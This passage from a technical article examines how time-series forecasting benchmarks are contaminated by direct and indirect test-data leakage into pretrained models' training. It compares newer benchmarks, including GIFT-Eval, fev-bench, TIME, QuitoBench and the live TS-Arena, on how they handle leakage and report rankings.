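Roque and colleagues and Moretti and colleagues tested point forecasts, and the third study relies on a long-horizon benchmark that is also mostly for point forecasts. The causes they identify can affect probabilistic forecasts too. For example, a parameter that helps a model learn a client's usual load moves the centre of the predictive distribution, which also improves the CRPS.

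In fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues score the same models on 100 forecasting tasks by both absolute error and quantile loss. In their published summary of 12 models, the first eight places are the same on both measures, and only two models swap places below that. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, is ninth on absolute error and eleventh on quantile loss, while the neural network TFT is eleventh and ninth.

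Averaged over many tasks, the two kinds of ranking therefore agree closely, except for models that predict the spread much better or worse than the centre. The agreement could be weaker on a single dataset. Because the data are rescaled, the squared errors in the table above also give every series similar weight, whereas the largest clients dominate the normalised CRPS. The reversals probably occur under CRPS too, but their size has to be measured separately.

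### Two ways for the future to leak into training

A zero-shot test, in which a pretrained model forecasts series without training on them, is valid only if those series are new to the model. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this condition can fail.

Direct leakage means that the test data are in the training collection. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 pretrained models. Only 6 per cent, about 24 datasets, had not been used to train any of the models. Teams often test on datasets that other teams use for training, and the overlap is hard to spot because datasets circulate under several names. Electricity, for example, also appears as "ECL" and under Trindade's original title.

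The effect of leakage can be large. One benchmark accidentally included three datasets on which some of its models had trained. Meyer and colleagues calculated that, on those datasets, these models led the best of the others by 47 to 184 per cent in squared error. A lead above 100 per cent is possible only if it is measured relative to the smaller error. On the remaining datasets, the best pretrained model led by only 0.3 to 14 per cent. The datasets also differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

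Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) introduced *GIFT-Eval*, a benchmark with its own training collection that excludes the test data. To test the effect of leakage, they trained the model Moirai on this collection and compared it with an earlier Moirai whose training data included 0.1 per cent of the test data. According to Meyer and colleagues' analysis of the results, the leak lowered the average percentage error by 4 points for the small model, 13 for the medium one and 34 for the large one. The effect apparently grew with model size because larger models memorise more of their training data.

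Those averages call for some caution because the two Moirai versions also differ in the rest of their training data. Meyer and colleagues' table also seems to contain a copying error, because the short and medium results for one traffic dataset are identical to the medium and long results for another. The leak did not always help either, as the version with the leak was worse at all three sizes on taxi data at the medium horizon.

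Indirect leakage needs no shared series at all. As in M4's daily data, other series from the test period can reveal what happened then. The clearest demonstration, by Rodrigo and Ortiz, uses public transport in Madrid:

1. They withheld the metro's passenger numbers completely.
2. They trained one model on bus, train and road traffic up to the start of the test period.
3. They trained a second model on the same series, but continued them through the test period.
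4. Both models forecast the metro.

Neither model was trained on any metro data. The first had a mean absolute error of 439 and the second 248, 43 per cent lower.

In Madrid nearly all the training series were closely related to the target. Meyer and colleagues also tested a case with a smaller share of related series, the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained small Transformers on 484 series, of which only seven were stock indices, and withheld the American S&P 500. Extending the seven indices from December 2019 to the end of 2020 reduced the average error during the crash from 217 to 190 points. The error fell in eight of ten training runs. After the beginning of May, the models trained with and without the 2020 index data were equally accurate on average.

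Ten runs reduce the influence of the random seed, but they all cover the same crash and the same index. The experiment shows that a small share of related series can be enough to cause indirect leakage. It does not measure how much this leakage raises the scores of the large pretrained models in use, which Meyer and colleagues acknowledge is still largely unknown.

### Which of the five datasets are affected?

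Solar is the clearest case. The training collection of Chronos, a family of pretrained models from Amazon, includes simulated solar output for all US states at five-minute and hourly intervals. It therefore covers the Alabama plants during the test week in October 2006. Lag-Llama and TinyTimeMixers were also trained on the Alabama data, using the version in the Monash archive. The TiRex and Toto papers left the dataset out as a precaution because its different versions were confusing. The Sundial paper states that overlaps with GIFT-Eval's test data were removed, but does not list them.

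Meyer and colleagues mention a peer-reviewed study in which every pretrained model had already been trained on Electricity. They also found signs that Google's TimesFM was trained on the hourly Traffic data and then evaluated on the same data as part of the Monash archive.

The dataset version matters here as much as it does for comparing scores, because a model may have trained on a version of "Traffic" that includes no hours from `traffic_nips`. The table below compares the GluonTS test sets with the public copies that a training collection is likely to contain.

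| Test set | Likely training copy | Does the copy include the test days? |
|---|---|---|
| `solar_nips` | All US states, 2006 | Yes, for the same plants |
| `electricity_nips` | 321 clients, 2012 to 2014 | Yes, if the test week is in September 2014 |
| `traffic_nips` | 862 sensors, 2015 and 2016 | No |
| `m4_hourly` | The competition's published files | Yes, unless the last 48 hours were removed |
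| `wiki2000_nips` | Kaggle page views from July 2015 | No |

The two entries marked "No" still carry some risk of leakage. Both training copies come from after the test period, so a model could learn which pages later became popular or how traffic on a freeway developed. Other records of the test days could also leak information indirectly, as weather data from the American South in October 2006 would reveal a good deal about Solar.

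The training overlap that model makers declare depends on the reporting rules they follow. Fev-bench requires them to report every task whose dataset they trained on at the same frequency. The declared share of its 100 tasks is 0 per cent for Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt and TabPFN-TS, 1 per cent for TiRex, 8 per cent for FlowState and Toto, 10 per cent for TimesFM-2.5 and 28 per cent for Moirai-2.0.

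Under these declarations, training on the same dataset at another frequency does not count as leakage. Fev-bench includes the 137 Alabama plants as daily and weekly series. If Chronos-Bolt trained on the Chronos collection described above, its training data included the hourly values behind the daily values it forecasts, yet its declaration of 0 per cent is still correct under the rules. Meyer and colleagues argue that such variants should count as leakage, because the same clouds and seasons appear at every frequency. Their argument is convincing for Solar, since a cloudy day lowers both the hourly and the daily values.

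They therefore ask that any test of pretrained models use data too new to be in any training collection, and that every test value be later than the last training value of any model in the comparison. None of the five datasets can meet these conditions, because their data all come from before the M4 competition ended in May 2018 and the oldest of the 22 models dates from 2023.

### What newer benchmarks change

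Five newer benchmarks deal with these problems in different ways.

| Benchmark | Data | Tasks | Probabilistic score | Treatment of leakage | How it reports rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval (2024) | 23 public datasets | 97 | Normalised CRPS | Clean training collection; makers disclose overlap | Averages over tasks |
| fev-bench (2025) | 96 public datasets | 100 | Scaled quantile loss | Makers disclose overlap; affected scores are replaced | Win rates with 95% intervals |
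| TIME (2026) | 50 datasets rarely or never used before | 98 | CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast | New data | Separate rankings by task and by type of series |
| QuitoBench (2026) | 1,290 series from one company | 18 settings | None | Data from a private source | Average ranks and significance tests |
| TS-Arena (2026) | 186 live energy series | 14 daily challenges | None yet | Forecasts due before the outcomes exist | Elo ratings with intervals |

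**GIFT-Eval** relies on the older datasets more than its size suggests. Of its 144,246 series, 99,974 come from M4, and the Alabama solar plants appear at four frequencies. M4's large share does not distort the overall result much, because each combination of dataset, frequency and horizon counts once. The hourly M4 series form one of the 97 tasks, with the usual 48-hour horizon. *One-Embedding-Fits-All* (2025) reproduces the task list, which puts these hourly series under economics and finance, although the M4 organisers put all 414 under "Other".

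Aksu and colleagues reserve the last 10 per cent of each dataset for testing and use non-overlapping windows. For Solar, the test period would be about five weeks instead of one. The clean training collection allows a fair comparison between models that use it, but developers who train on more data have to disclose any overlap with the test data themselves.

When developers disclose that their model trained on a task's data, fev-bench takes the unusual step of replacing the model's result with that of Chronos-Bolt, a strong model with no declared overlap. Developers therefore lose little by admitting leakage, and have little to gain from training on the test data. Dropping the affected tasks for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new submission. As a check, Shchur and colleagues removed the ten tasks with declared overlap for at least one model, excluding Moirai-2.0 because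 its list of such tasks was too long. The ranking of the other models did not change.

The benchmark also changes the score by dividing each series' quantile loss by the average error of a seasonal naive forecast on that series' past. This keeps the score proper and lets series with small values count as much as those with large values. But the quantile levels still run only from 0.1 to 0.9, so the score provides no more information about the tails than the usual CRPS.

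Its confidence intervals address the concern about dataset selection that Roque and colleagues raised. Chronos-2 is significantly ahead of the other models, but TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 could easily swap second and third place. Shchur and colleagues say they put broad coverage and speed ahead of complete protection from leakage. They consider self-reporting the only practical option for a public benchmark, because nobody can yet reliably detect whether a model trained on a given series.

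**TIME** uses unfamiliar data to reduce the risk of leakage. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 datasets from governments, companies and other sources that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, and set each horizon according to what a user of the data would need. This protection is temporary because, as Shchur and colleagues point out, new models can train on the data once they are public. Indirect leakage also remains possible from the start because the data are historical.

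The cleaning procedure can also distort the scoring of probabilistic forecasts. An automatic filter replaces any value more than nine interquartile ranges from the local median with the previous value. Qiao and colleagues chose this wide limit to keep genuine spikes, but it can still remove them. If a Wikipedia page usually gets about 1,000 views a day, with an interquartile range of 200, the filter replaces anything above 2,800. It would therefore erase a day of 50,000 views when the page's subject won an award, and a model that allowed for such a day would score worse because of its wide upper tail.

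Qiao and colleagues found that rankings depend on how the results are combined. The model Toto, for example, ranks third on series whose statistical behaviour changes over time and sixth on the rest. The researchers do not settle which level of averaging is best. They warn that a flat, cautious forecast can score well while missing every visible pattern.

In *QuitoBench*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort series into eight groups by the strength of their trend, the strength of their seasonality and how regular they are overall. They found that half of GIFT-Eval's series fall into just one group. Their own benchmark balances the mix, with about 160 series in each group, all measuring the load on applications of the Chinese payment platform Alipay.

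Xue and colleagues state that using a private source rules out both direct and indirect leakage. This was plausible for direct leakage until they published the data. The claim is too strong for indirect leakage, because a model could have trained on other series from the summer of 2023 that reflect the same holidays or events. The test period is also short. Each model's roughly 16 million predictions all cover the same 23 days, from 28 July to 19 August 2023. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that one company's data may not represent other systems and that their results may not apply to probabilistic forecasts.

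### Forecasting before the answer exists

**TS-Arena** is the only one of the five that meets both conditions of Meyer and colleagues. *TS-Arena* (2026) describes how a round works, for example for German electricity consumption at 15-minute intervals:

1. At 8:00 a.m. (UTC) the platform publishes the latest 1,000 values of each series.
2. Participants have until 8:14 to submit forecasts for the next day.
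3. The platform closes the round before the next value arrives and rejects anything later.
4. When the day is over, it computes the errors and updates the ratings.

No model's training data can contain tomorrow's consumption. The published results for 2025 are a slightly weaker test, because the platform ran the models afterwards on recorded data. Each model took part only from its release date, so its training data could not have included the test days. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), which tests carbon-intensity forecasts similarly, avoids calling such a test live.

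Chronos-2 has the highest Elo rating for 2025, at 1,289, followed by TiRex at 1,270 and Moirai-2 at 1,263. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a model gains points when it beats another in the same round. The intervals around these ratings extend 70 to 100 points each way, so the order of the three is uncertain.

The platform calculates the intervals by replaying the same rounds 500 times in random order and recording how much the final rating varies. They therefore measure the effect of the order, but not whether another year's weather and prices would have favoured another model. According to *TS-Arena*, models with a longer record should also have narrower intervals, but the published figures do not show this. Chronos-Bolt's base version took part in 5,090 rounds and has an interval of +94 and −88 points, while Chronos-2 took part in 1,488 and has an almost equally wide interval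 of +82 and −101.

The platform covers only energy, gives models no weather forecasts and leaves out power from coal and gas. It scores point forecasts, and probabilistic scores are planned. The carbon-intensity study describes another live benchmark, Impermanent, which collects both point and probabilistic forecasts of activity on the software platform GitHub before the outcomes are known. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) presents a live benchmark with a continuously updated leaderboard.

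In a live test, developers have to wait for new data to find out whether a change to a model helped. Shchur and colleagues argue that a wait of months makes such tests unsuitable for developing models. TS-Arena releases its past rounds every quarter to allow faster experiments, but those rounds are then historical data, suitable only for testing models that finished training before the rounds took place.

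### Keep the old datasets or retire them?

The case for retiring the five datasets is strongest for pretrained models. A good zero-shot score on Solar or Electricity could mean that the model forecasts well or that it memorized the data during pretraining, and nobody outside the company that trained it can tell which. Models trained from scratch don't have this problem, but researchers have been choosing designs by their scores on the same few test days since 2019, so some of the progress may not extend to other days.

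One argument for keeping these datasets is that they are small, load with one line of code and have years of published scores. Someone who has reimplemented DeepAR can run it on Electricity and expect a normalised CRPS near 0.05. A result of 0.09 probably means there is a mistake in the code or the data. Newer benchmarks do not yet have as long a record of results, although fev-bench has a reduced version with 20 tasks for quick experiments.

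The known defects can also be useful, because poorly designed models fail on false zeros, nights without solar output and sudden spikes in page views. For example, the Solar dataset can reveal that a model predicts negative power at midnight, so finding that fault doesn't require a larger benchmark.

Developers can use these datasets to reject a pretrained model, even if it was trained on the test data. Leakage should improve a model's score, so it doesn't explain a loss to the seasonal naive forecast. But it could explain a good score, so recommending a model requires data from after its training.
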